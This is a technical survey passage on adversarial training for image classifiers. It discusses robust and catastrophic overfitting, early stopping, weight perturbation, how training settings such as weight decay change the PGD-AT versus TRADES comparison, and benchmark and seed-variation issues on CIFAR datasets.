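Fast training methods can benefit from early stopping unintentionally. A 50-epoch run of single-step FGSM training, in which the learning rate rose and then fell, ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, while a 200-epoch run peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 40.2%. Designers who choose a short schedule to save time may therefore finish near the peak, which would make their method look better than it should when compared with a PGD-AT network trained to the end.

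### Choosing a checkpoint without the test images

One objection to these results is that the best checkpoints were chosen by their scores on the test images, which are supposed to play no part in producing the network. The highest of many scores also tends to be inflated by luck.

To check how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and chose the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the held-out images. Its robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test images. The difference is about 20 images out of 10,000. A score on 1,000 images is too imprecise to separate neighbouring checkpoints but precise enough to detect a fall of eight points.

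This result comes from one run with one network and covers only the choice among checkpoints. Designers who also use the test images to choose a loss, its weight and a learning rate have many more chances to pick a lucky result. But choosing only the checkpoint this way seems to inflate scores very little, so it can't account for the eight points that early stopping gained.

Held-out images are still needed to decide when to stop training with newer optimisers. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a recent alternative to standard gradient descent, made robust accuracy rise much faster in the first 15 epochs but did not prevent robust overfitting later. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by robust accuracy on validation images. If a network has to resist several kinds of perturbation, the checkpoint should be chosen by its robust accuracy against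 all of them at once.

### Weight penalties, cutout, mixup and unlabelled data

Early stopping discards the second half of training, so it would be better to prevent the decline. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting:

- **Weight penalties** add a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. The ℓ1 penalty uses their absolute values and the ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, their squares.
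- **Cutout** hides a random square of each training image.
- **Mixup** trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- **Unlabelled data** adds 500,000 web images, with labels guessed as in robust self-training.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) repeats most of these tests, averaging over five runs. Both papers used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the table, the PGD-10 columns come from Rice and colleagues and the PGD-20 columns from the later paper.

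| Remedy | Best, PGD-10 | End, PGD-10 | Best, PGD-20 | End, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | – | 52.79% | 44.44% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 51.95% | 48.76% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 51.60% | 47.37% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 52.78% | 50.37% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.87% | 49.76% |
| Unlabelled data | 59.8% | 52.9% | – | – |

(Rice and colleagues give two different final figures for the ℓ2 penalty.)

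In the repeated tests, all four remedies reduced the decline, but none raised the peak by more than a tenth of a point. The small gains for mixup and the ℓ2 penalty in the earlier experiment are within the range of random variation. Rice and colleagues found it hard to set the strength of a penalty, because weak penalties left the overfitting in place and strong ones made accuracy on training and test images match only by lowering both.

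Early stopping combined with unlabelled data was the only method that clearly improved on early stopping alone. Even then, the choice of checkpoint mattered because robust accuracy varied by almost ten points late in training.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

These failures might suggest that early-stopped PGD-AT was already near the limit of what 50,000 images allow. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* is evidence that it wasn't. Its method, AWP, attacks the weights as well as the images, and trains the network to keep its loss low under both:

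min_θ max_{v} E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{x′ ∈ B(x, ε)} L(θ + v, x′, y) ], with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for every layer l

Here v is a change to the weights, θ_l and v_l are the parts of θ and v that belong to layer l, and ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean norm. Each image has its own perturbation, but v is the same for the whole batch.

The limit on v is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights means little. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have length 20 can change by at most 0.1.

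One training step has four parts:

1. Run PGD on the batch as usual, with the weights at θ.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss with respect to the weights. Move each layer uphill by the full permitted amount, v_l = γ‖θ_l‖ g_l/‖g_l‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at the perturbed weights θ + v.
4. Remove v, and use the gradient from part 3 to update θ.

AWP adds about 8% to the training time. On the ResNet-18, it raised the best robust accuracy of PGD-AT under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39%. Robust accuracy was still 54.73% at the end of training, almost two points above the best checkpoint from plain PGD-AT.

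The direction of the weight change matters. Random changes of up to 30% of a layer's size barely improved robust accuracy, and changes of 60% or more reduced it.

AWP also works with other losses. These results are for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, using the best checkpoint for each attack:

| Method | PGD-20 | PGD-20 with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.10% | 58.14% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
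| TRADES | 56.33% | 59.27% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 58.56% | 60.68% | 51.10% | 54.23% |

Under AutoAttack, the gains are 1.4 points for PGD-AT and 3.1 for both TRADES and MART, while clean accuracy changes by less than a point. The larger gains may be somewhat overstated, because some of the improvement could come from newer training settings if the comparison reused older results for plain TRADES and MART. Plain TRADES has exactly the leaderboard's score for the published network, and plain MART's PGD-20 score is identical to the one in the MART paper.

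In the table, MART without AWP leads PGD-AT by 2.5 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 1.5 under AutoAttack, so its apparent advantage depended on the attack. With AWP, TRADES leads both PGD-AT and MART by about two points under AutoAttack. Sampling error would not easily explain a gap that large, so it is evidence that the choice of loss can matter.

### Explanations of robust overfitting

Ordinary training seldom has this problem, so an explanation should involve something specific to training on attacked images. The accounts below differ in emphasis, and several could be true at once.

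Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) begin their explanation in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* with the learning rate. (The first author is not the Wang of the MART paper.) At a high learning rate, the network can't fit every attacked image, and robust accuracy levels off. After the learning rate drops, smaller updates let the network memorise fine patterns that the attack adds to the training images.

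Suppose PGD adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training photograph of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the drop, the network learns to classify that image as a cat, and so partly associates the dog-like pattern with cats. An attacker can then push the classification of a test photograph of a dog towards "cat" by adding a dog-like pattern.

Several of their experiments support this:

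- Without a drop in the learning rate, PGD-AT didn't overfit. Whenever they introduced a drop, overfitting followed immediately, and larger drops made it worse.
- They saved attacked images that had fooled the network at epoch 60. Without a drop, later versions of the network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. With a drop, they classified most of them correctly.
- If the network had often mistaken cats for dogs on training images before the drop, it tended to mistake dogs for cats on test images afterwards. The same held for other pairs of classes. Without a drop there was almost no such relation.

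On SVHN, however, Rice and colleagues saw overfitting before any drop in the learning rate. They had started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, so overfitting may depend on the low rate itself, which training usually reaches through a drop.

Other papers focus on the labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels, which assign all the probability to a single class. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that these labels are partly wrong for attacked images. If an attack makes a cat look a little like a dog, "100% cat" is no longer accurate, but training still uses it as the label. Replacing the labels with adjusted versions of the network's own probabilities reduced the overfitting.

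Some training images may do more harm than others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that, in a simple two-class model where hard examples have a useful signal smaller than ε, adding them to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy. If the signal is 5 units and the attacker can subtract 8, the result is −3, which points to the wrong class. The proof shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it causes the decline in real networks.

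Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied which features a network stops using during training. Some features are shared by several classes, such as wheels by cars and trucks. These features help to rule out the other classes, but they also raise the score of a wrong class, so a network trained with one-hot labels can lower its training loss further by not using them. Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked images, and compared the classes. In a 200-epoch run, the overlap between classes grew until the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had shrunk considerably by the end.

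When they trained with softer labels from another network, both the overlap and the robust accuracy fell much less. This fits their explanation and the label explanations equally well. A more direct test would preserve the common features without changing the labels.

Another explanation is that the loss becomes more sensitive to the weights after the best checkpoint. Small random changes to the weights, which barely altered the loss on attacked images before that point, then raise it sharply. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports this pattern for several networks, datasets and learning-rate schedules. It tests the explanation with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which flattens the loss by training the network under harmful changes to its weights. As γ, the limit on the relative size of those changes, increased, the loss became flatter and the gap between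 training and test accuracy narrowed. But flatness alone isn't enough, because at γ = 0.02 robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

Two other methods that smooth training also help. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that under an ℓ∞ limit a tiny change to the weights can move the worst attacked image from one corner of the permitted cube to another, so the gradient can jump. In their experiments, an optimiser that smooths the loss over nearby weights improved robust accuracy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, report less overfitting when they average the weights from before and after each epoch, counting the earlier ones more heavily as training goes on. However, their theorem shows only that averaging keeps the network close to its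 previous state, which would slow improvement as well as decline.

Sharpness may result from memorisation rather than being a separate cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images on which a network resisted attacks at its peak robustness but not at the end of training. The network still classified the unaltered images correctly, so it had kept the useful features and lost only the margin around these images. The paper attributes this loss to memorised noise that an attacker can exploit.

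The evidence is strongest that memorisation at low learning rates contributes, because experimenters could switch the overfitting on and off. No single explanation is generally accepted, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists others, based on the stability of training and the complexity of what a network must represent. None of these mechanisms is specific to one loss. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points with PGD-AT, 6.1 with single-step training and 5.6 with TRADES.

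### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Single-step training can also fail much more suddenly. In one run described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The network still resisted FGSM, the attack used in training, so the training loss looked normal.

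Wong and colleagues had named this catastrophic overfitting, and Rice and colleagues distinguish it from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, the network adapts to a weak attack, and a stronger attack reveals the failure even on training images. In robust overfitting, the network adapts to the training images, and even the attack used in training succeeds more often on new images, which testing on training images can't reveal.

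FGSM training can suffer from both collapse and a gradual decline in robust accuracy. With a 200-epoch schedule, the step size of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues had recommended eventually caused a collapse. A step size of 7/255 avoided it, but robust accuracy still declined gradually.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* attributes it to the weights gradually moving in a direction that the training loss doesn't reflect. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns a fixed response to a trigger pattern. On this view, the network learns to recognise the perturbation that FGSM adds instead of how to resist perturbations in general. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links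 the collapse to gradients becoming concentrated in a few pixel values.

*SORA* surveys remedies such as adding more random noise before the attack step, adapting the step size and penalising unusual adversarial examples, but these don't always work. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a method with a modified attack step and two such safeguards scored 49.62% under AutoAttack. With the same safeguards but the ordinary FGSM step, one of three runs collapsed. A paper that reports only the last checkpoint of a single run of such a baseline could therefore show almost any new method beating it by more than 40 points.

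## Experiments that equalise the other training settings

Research teams choose other training settings besides the loss, the attack and when to stop. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues looked up these settings for 21 methods and found little agreement, even though all the methods were for CIFAR-10. The peak learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, the number of epochs from 30 to 300, and the batch size (the number of images per weight update) from 32 to 256. Four methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only the original PGD-AT, Free training and one later method agreed on every setting in the list.

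Rice and colleagues prompted the search by finding that early-stopped PGD-AT does as well as TRADES or better, although the TRADES code also stops early. If the TRADES loss helps at all, TRADES should stay ahead when both methods stop at a good moment, so either the loss adds nothing or something else was making TRADES less robust. Pang and colleagues also point out that the newer PGD-AT networks beat Mądry's original even without early stopping, but the gap is fairly small (48.6% compared with 47.04%) and the attacks differed slightly.

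### Changing one setting at a time

To find the missing factor, Pang and colleagues trained networks with PGD-AT and a default recipe, then changed one setting at a time. The recipe, which mostly follows Rice and colleagues, uses batches of 128 images, gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Training lasts 110 epochs, and the learning rate drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. They used the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy.

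| Setting | Change from the default | Network | Attack | Default | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0005 to 0.0001 | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19% | 46.43% |
| Batch size | 128 to 512, same learning rate | WRN-34-10 | PGD-10 | 56.60% | 50.17% |
| Batch size | 128 to 512, learning rate × 4 | WRN-34-10 | PGD-10 | 56.60% | 55.49% |
| Optimiser | Momentum to Adam | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% | 44.04% |
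| Label smoothing | 0 to 0.2 | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19% | 53.00% |
| Activation function | ReLU to Softplus | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19% | 52.70% |
| Batch normalisation | Training to evaluation mode | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19% | 51.93% |
| Warm-up | Learning rate rises over 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% | 48.26% |

Weight decay matters most in practice because published methods differ in it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual momentum of 0.9, which amplifies the effect of each gradient about tenfold, a weight decay of 0.0005 would shrink a weight by about 18% per epoch if the loss did not restore it, and a value of 0.0001 would shrink it by about 4%. Weight decay can change robustness while barely changing clean accuracy. On WRN-34-10, as weight decay increased through the three common values, clean accuracy was 85.87%, 86.14% and 86.07%, while accuracy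 under AutoAttack rose from 46.43% to 48.72% to 52.19%.

Robust overfitting explains at most part of this. With a smaller weight decay, the network learned faster but began to overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues repeated those runs and lowered the learning rate earlier, at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then matched that of the network with a weight decay of 0.0005, but robust accuracy was still lower. Rice and colleagues had also tested weight decay, but only from 0.0005 upwards, in tenfold steps, so they did not try the smaller values that many other teams were using.

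The effect of batch size depends on the learning rate. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, so a common rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 images led to a drop of 6.4 points without this adjustment and 1.1 points with it. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, trailed by 4.5 points, possibly for a similar reason. The table of optimisers lists only one learning rate for it, 0.0001, and a schedule that suits ordinary gradient descent.

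Activation functions, which transform the output of each unit in the network, also interact with other settings. Four of the eight compared needed a weight decay of 0.00005 because they performed much worse with the default value. Softplus, a smooth version of the standard ReLU, helped slightly.

Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others in each training label. On WRN-34-10 it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 0.8 points. PGD-10 accuracy kept rising up to the strongest smoothing tested, 0.4, but AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 0.2. Because smoothing can mask gradients, Pang and colleagues recommend careful testing whenever a defence uses it.

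Batch normalisation rescales the network's internal features. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses stored averages. If the training attack runs in training mode, those averages also include images from the intermediate steps of PGD, which the network never trains on. Switching the attack to evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

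These gains were not fully additive when Pang and colleagues combined the settings. The best combination on WRN-34-10 scored 53.01%, only 0.8 points above the default recipe.

### PGD-AT and TRADES with the same settings

The TRADES code uses a weight decay of 0.0002 and runs the training attack in evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with those settings and with the ones from their recipe. These are the AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10 at 8/255:

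| Weight decay | Batch-normalisation mode | PGD-AT | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Training | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 |
| 0.0002 | Evaluation | – | 51.54% | – |
| 0.0005 | Training | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 |
| 0.0005 | Evaluation | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.87 |

If each method keeps the settings from its published code, PGD-AT wins by 52.19% to 51.54%. With the same settings for both, TRADES wins by 1.6 to 2.2 points. The comparison with published settings mixes three differences:

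51.54 − 52.19 = (51.54 − 53.80) + (53.80 − 51.93) + (51.93 − 52.19) = −2.26 + 1.87 − 0.26 = −0.65

The first bracket is what TRADES loses through its smaller weight decay, the second is the effect of the method itself, and the third is the effect of the normalisation mode on PGD-AT. The effect of weight decay is slightly larger than that of the method and has the opposite sign. A baseline with a poorly matched weight decay could distort the result far more in the other direction, since TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 beats PGD-AT with 0.0001 by 7.4 points.

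This largely explains the puzzling early-stopping result. Rice and colleagues found that PGD-AT led TRADES by 1.8 points at the best checkpoints under PGD-10. Pang and colleagues found almost the same lead under PGD-10 with the published settings, 56.60% to 54.58%, but with matched settings TRADES led by 0.8 to 2.5 points. TRADES had scored lower mostly because of its weight decay setting.

The reversal depends on a retrained version of TRADES that scored lower than the original. This version kept the published weight decay and normalisation mode but followed the new recipe's 110-epoch schedule. At TRADES's own perturbation limit of 0.031, it scored 51.85%, 1.2 points below the 53.08% that RobustBench lists for the original network. The original network would therefore not have lost to the new PGD-AT network. The lead of TRADES under matched settings is better supported, because it also appears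 in all three matched comparisons on the wider WRN-34-20, at 1.0 to 2.2 points.

Training settings can reverse a ranking, but defences can still differ when those settings are equal. A lead of 1.6 points is well outside sampling error for two networks tested on the same images, and six comparisons favour the same method. The choice between PGD-AT and TRADES therefore does affect robustness, though less than the choice of weight decay.

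### Halting the training attack early

Pang and colleagues also tested friendly adversarial training, in which PGD takes at most τ more steps once the network misclassifies a training image. They trained a ResNet-18 and raised τ by one at each of two chosen epochs.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ten steps | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Halted early, τ rises at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
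| Halted early, τ rises at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Halted early, τ rises at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Early halting raises clean accuracy by three to four points. It lowers robustness by less than one point under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. A team may still want that trade-off. The robustness loss may also depend on the other training settings. RobustBench lists friendly adversarial training at 53.51% on WRN-34-10, above the 52.19% of the default PGD-AT recipe on the same architecture, though the designers of the friendly method chose their own settings for that network.

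### Over twenty fast methods in one codebase

Most research teams compare their method with a handful of others, but in *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods in a single codebase. Nearly all of the twenty were designed to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Every method trains the same network, a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets, without extra data. Training takes 100 epochs with batches of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and label smoothing of 0.4. Pan and Yao choose the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and run each method with three random seeds.

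The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with the standard deviation between seeds for some of the methods, and the training time on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Except for PGD-AT and GAT, the methods shown are variants of single-step training that differ in where the attack starts or what penalty they add to the loss. GAT is also a fast method, and it adds a guiding term to the attack.

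| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 44 |
| GAT | 49.15 ± 0.15 | 22.06 ± 0.08 | 11.33 ± 0.06 | 48 |
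| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 30 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 32 |
| PGD-AT without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 116 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 32 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 49 |

With equal training settings on CIFAR-10, the seven best fast methods lie within one point of each other, and the best of them is 0.4 points behind PGD-AT with weight averaging. The worst methods are far behind, so equalising the settings does not remove all the differences between methods. The leaderboard has a similar tight group at the top and long tail.

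Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT with much less computation. How far this holds depends on which PGD-AT result they are compared with. The paper describes weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training, as a uniform part of the recipe. Yet its tables list PGD-AT both with and without it, and the two results differ by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10. If the fast methods all used weight averaging, the fair comparison is with the stronger PGD-AT result. No fast method beats that result on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, though several come close in less than half the time.

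The weaker PGD-AT result is also 4.2 points below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues got with PGD-AT on a ResNet-18. Both teams used a weight decay of 0.0005 and chose the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy, but they differed in label smoothing and learning-rate schedule. Using the same settings for every method in a study can therefore still leave one of them poorly tuned.

Some methods' rankings also depend on the dataset. NuAT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst of all the methods on the other two datasets. Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly preserved across datasets, which is true of LIET and FGSM-PGI but not of NuAT or GAT.

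The ranking also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, LIET is 1.6 points ahead of PGD-AT with weight averaging under PGD-10 (56.69% to 55.05%) but half a point behind under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao helped create LIET and three other methods in the benchmark. This is a reason to want an independent team to repeat their results, though it doesn't invalidate them, and the code is public.

### Separating the parts of one method

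A new method often changes several things at once, and an overall score doesn't reveal which of them helped. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, took apart two methods that try to enlarge the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. The simple method estimates the margin from a single gradient:

R ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_k is the logit of the strongest wrong class, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. The loss penalises images whose margin is too small. The complex method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), begins with a period of ordinary training (a burn-in) and adds a penalty that grows exponentially as the margin shrinks. It also searches for the actual boundary with the FAB attack, uses a smoothed version of that boundary, and computes a more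 exact gradient of the margin with respect to the weights.

Brooks and colleagues added most of these parts to the simple method separately or in small groups, using VGG-16, an older and smaller network design. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Clean | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
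| With burn-in and exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

In the middle column, the improved simple method beats DyART by almost 16 points, and its clean accuracy is also much better. Under AutoAttack, however, it classifies only 13 of 10,000 images correctly. The formula suggests a likely reason, although the experiments do not isolate it. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves R unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. But to save computation, the simple method treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights, so the updates favour larger logits. Attacks that use cross-entropy tend to fail on networks with very large logits.

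Brooks and colleagues list the burn-in and the exponential penalty among the parts that improve robustness, but in their AutoAttack tests neither part gave the simple method meaningful robustness. They attribute DyART's success to its more exact gradient, which is plausible because the other parts all failed without it. However, DyART also combines parts that they never tested together in the simple method, so the gradient may work only in combination with some of them.

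### Variation between seeds and the size of recent gains

The stable methods that Pan and Yao tested typically have standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points between seeds, but some of the others vary far more. ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The failed run would still have scored about 47% under PGD-10, so choosing its checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy did not reveal the failure. A single run could have made ELLE look competitive or useless, depending on the seed.

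Variation between seeds helps in judging small differences between methods. If single runs of two equally good methods each vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2 = 0.28 points, so gaps of up to about 0.55 points are unremarkable. Averaging three runs of each method lowers this limit to about 0.3 points. Even this limit is rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate.

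Liu and colleagues report 48.80% under AutoAttack for their weight-interpolation method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, compared with 48.40% for the best competing method. The tables don't include variation between seeds, and the 0.40-point lead could be due to chance. The method beat their PGD-AT baseline, which scored 46.33%, by about 2.5 points, but Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with PGD-AT. On the larger WRN-32-10, the new method scored 53.83%, against 50.38% for TRADES and 47.78% for PGD-AT. TRADES with well-chosen settings also reached 53.83% on the very similar WRN-34-10. The leads on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, at 1.8 and 1.7 points over the next-best method, are less likely to be due to chance, although weak baselines could still account for some of them.

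A doctoral thesis from December 2025, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, reports three seeds per method. In it, Lin studied training images whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it. These images suddenly become common when single-step training collapses, so his method, AAER, penalises them. In results that first appeared in 2023, adding AAER to N-FGSM raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 47.91 ± 0.29% to 48.31 ± 0.23% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. With three runs each, this gain of 0.40 points is not statistically significant. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM scored lower with AAER (47.38%) than without it (47.77%) under AutoAttack.

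AAER has a clear benefit at the larger limit of 16/255, where single-step training with an ordinary random start collapsed to 0.00% without AAER but kept 23.87% with it. An average over settings with and without collapse would obscure how much AAER's benefit differs between them.

Two other small leads look similar. Pan and Yao describe LIET as surpassing PGD-AT with weight averaging on Tiny-ImageNet, but its advantage is 0.11 points, about one standard error. The method in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* led its strongest competitor by 0.28 points at the best checkpoints. Any of these methods may be slightly better, but the experiments are too small to tell, and a ranking based on such gaps mostly reflects differences in seeds and settings.

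### One recipe or an equal tuning budget

Pang and colleagues recommend that designers either tune the training settings carefully on validation images or follow a long-established setup. Using the same settings for every method shows the effect of changing only the method, while tuning them for each method shows how well it can perform.

A shared recipe takes little effort to apply and is easy to check, but it usually comes from work on one of the methods being compared. Pang and colleagues' default, for example, was a PGD-AT recipe. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gained PGD-AT 3.5 points on WRN-34-10 and TRADES 2.9 in the same normalisation mode, but Free training gained only 1.4 and single-step training 1.1. A paper that fixed weight decay at 0.0002 for every method would look just as fair, but it would make Free and single-step training look closer to PGD-AT. Unsuitable settings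 may also explain NuAT's failure on CIFAR-100, although it may simply be a worse method there.

Many papers tune the new method and take the settings of the others from published code. In the thesis, Lin ran the competing methods with the settings in their official code but chose AAER's penalty weights separately for each dataset and attack limit. Designers can defend this practice by pointing out that the other teams had already tuned their own methods, although they did so for other networks and schedules.

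Even researchers who set out to tune every method can tune some more thoroughly than others. Brooks and colleagues searched 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and penalty weight for the simple method. For DyART, which takes a lot of compute, they tried 15 combinations with only three epochs of the DyART loss each, then retrained the best ten in full. They kept the four or five settings specific to DyART at values its designers had chosen for other networks. DyART was still more robust under AutoAttack, and the lighter tuning makes that result more convincing. If it had lost narrowly, the experiment could not have shown whether the method or the tuning was responsible.

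Searching over settings also inflates the best score by chance. If 36 settings are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best score will on average be about 0.4 points above the true level, which is as large as several of the gains above. Choosing the settings on held-out images, then training again with new seeds and testing once, removes this inflation.

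An equal budget can mean the same number of trials or the same amount of computation. On Lin's hardware, one epoch takes 59.1 seconds with ten-step PGD and 11.0 with single-step training, so an equal number of trials gives PGD-AT more than five times the computation. The comparison also depends on how many epochs each method gets. Free training reuses each batch and is meant to make fewer passes through the data, but Lin gave it as many epochs as the other methods. Each epoch took 43.8 seconds, four times as long as with single-step training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, free and single-step training took almost the same time.

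The best test of a claimed advantage is to make both kinds of comparison. TRADES leads PGD-AT on WRN-34-10 in both, but by less when each method uses its best settings. With the same settings, the lead is at least 1.6 points. If each method instead takes its best AutoAttack score from all the settings that Pang and colleagues tried at 8/255, TRADES has 53.88% and PGD-AT 53.01%, a lead of 0.9 points. This is not a proper equal-budget comparison, because PGD-AT had nine settings to choose from and TRADES five, and the scores come from the test images. On the wider network, the same calculation gives a lead of 0.7 points.

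## Experiments on pre-training, extra data and model size

When the other training settings are equal, TRADES beats PGD-AT by one or two points under AutoAttack, while extra training images can add almost nine points. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and researchers have supplemented them by pre-training on another dataset, adding unlabelled photographs or generating synthetic images. Anyone who compares defences without accounting for this extra data can mistake its gains for an effect of the loss function.

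### Adversarial pre-training

Pre-training means training a network on one dataset before training it, usually briefly, on the dataset of interest (fine-tuning). *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* pre-trains a WRN-28-10 on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels. The network learns ImageNet's 1,000 classes by adversarial training with an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. It is then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with five epochs of adversarial training at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual starting rate.

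Under 20-step PGD, this network had 57.4% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.5% and 24.3%. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

Much of the 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 depends on the baseline. In the paper, adversarially trained Wide ResNets reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but only 45.8% on the test images, a sign of robust overfitting. Fine-tuning the pre-trained network for five epochs at a low learning rate leaves little time for this. Rice and colleagues avoided it by early stopping, and their WRN-28-10 scored 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, without extra images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran the same kind of attack on the pre-trained network and got 58.2%.

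The advantage is slightly larger under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists the pre-trained network at 54.92%, 10.9 points above Mądry's network but only 1.5 above early-stopped PGD-AT. The early-stopped network on the leaderboard is larger than the pre-trained one, so pre-training probably adds a little more than 1.5 points.

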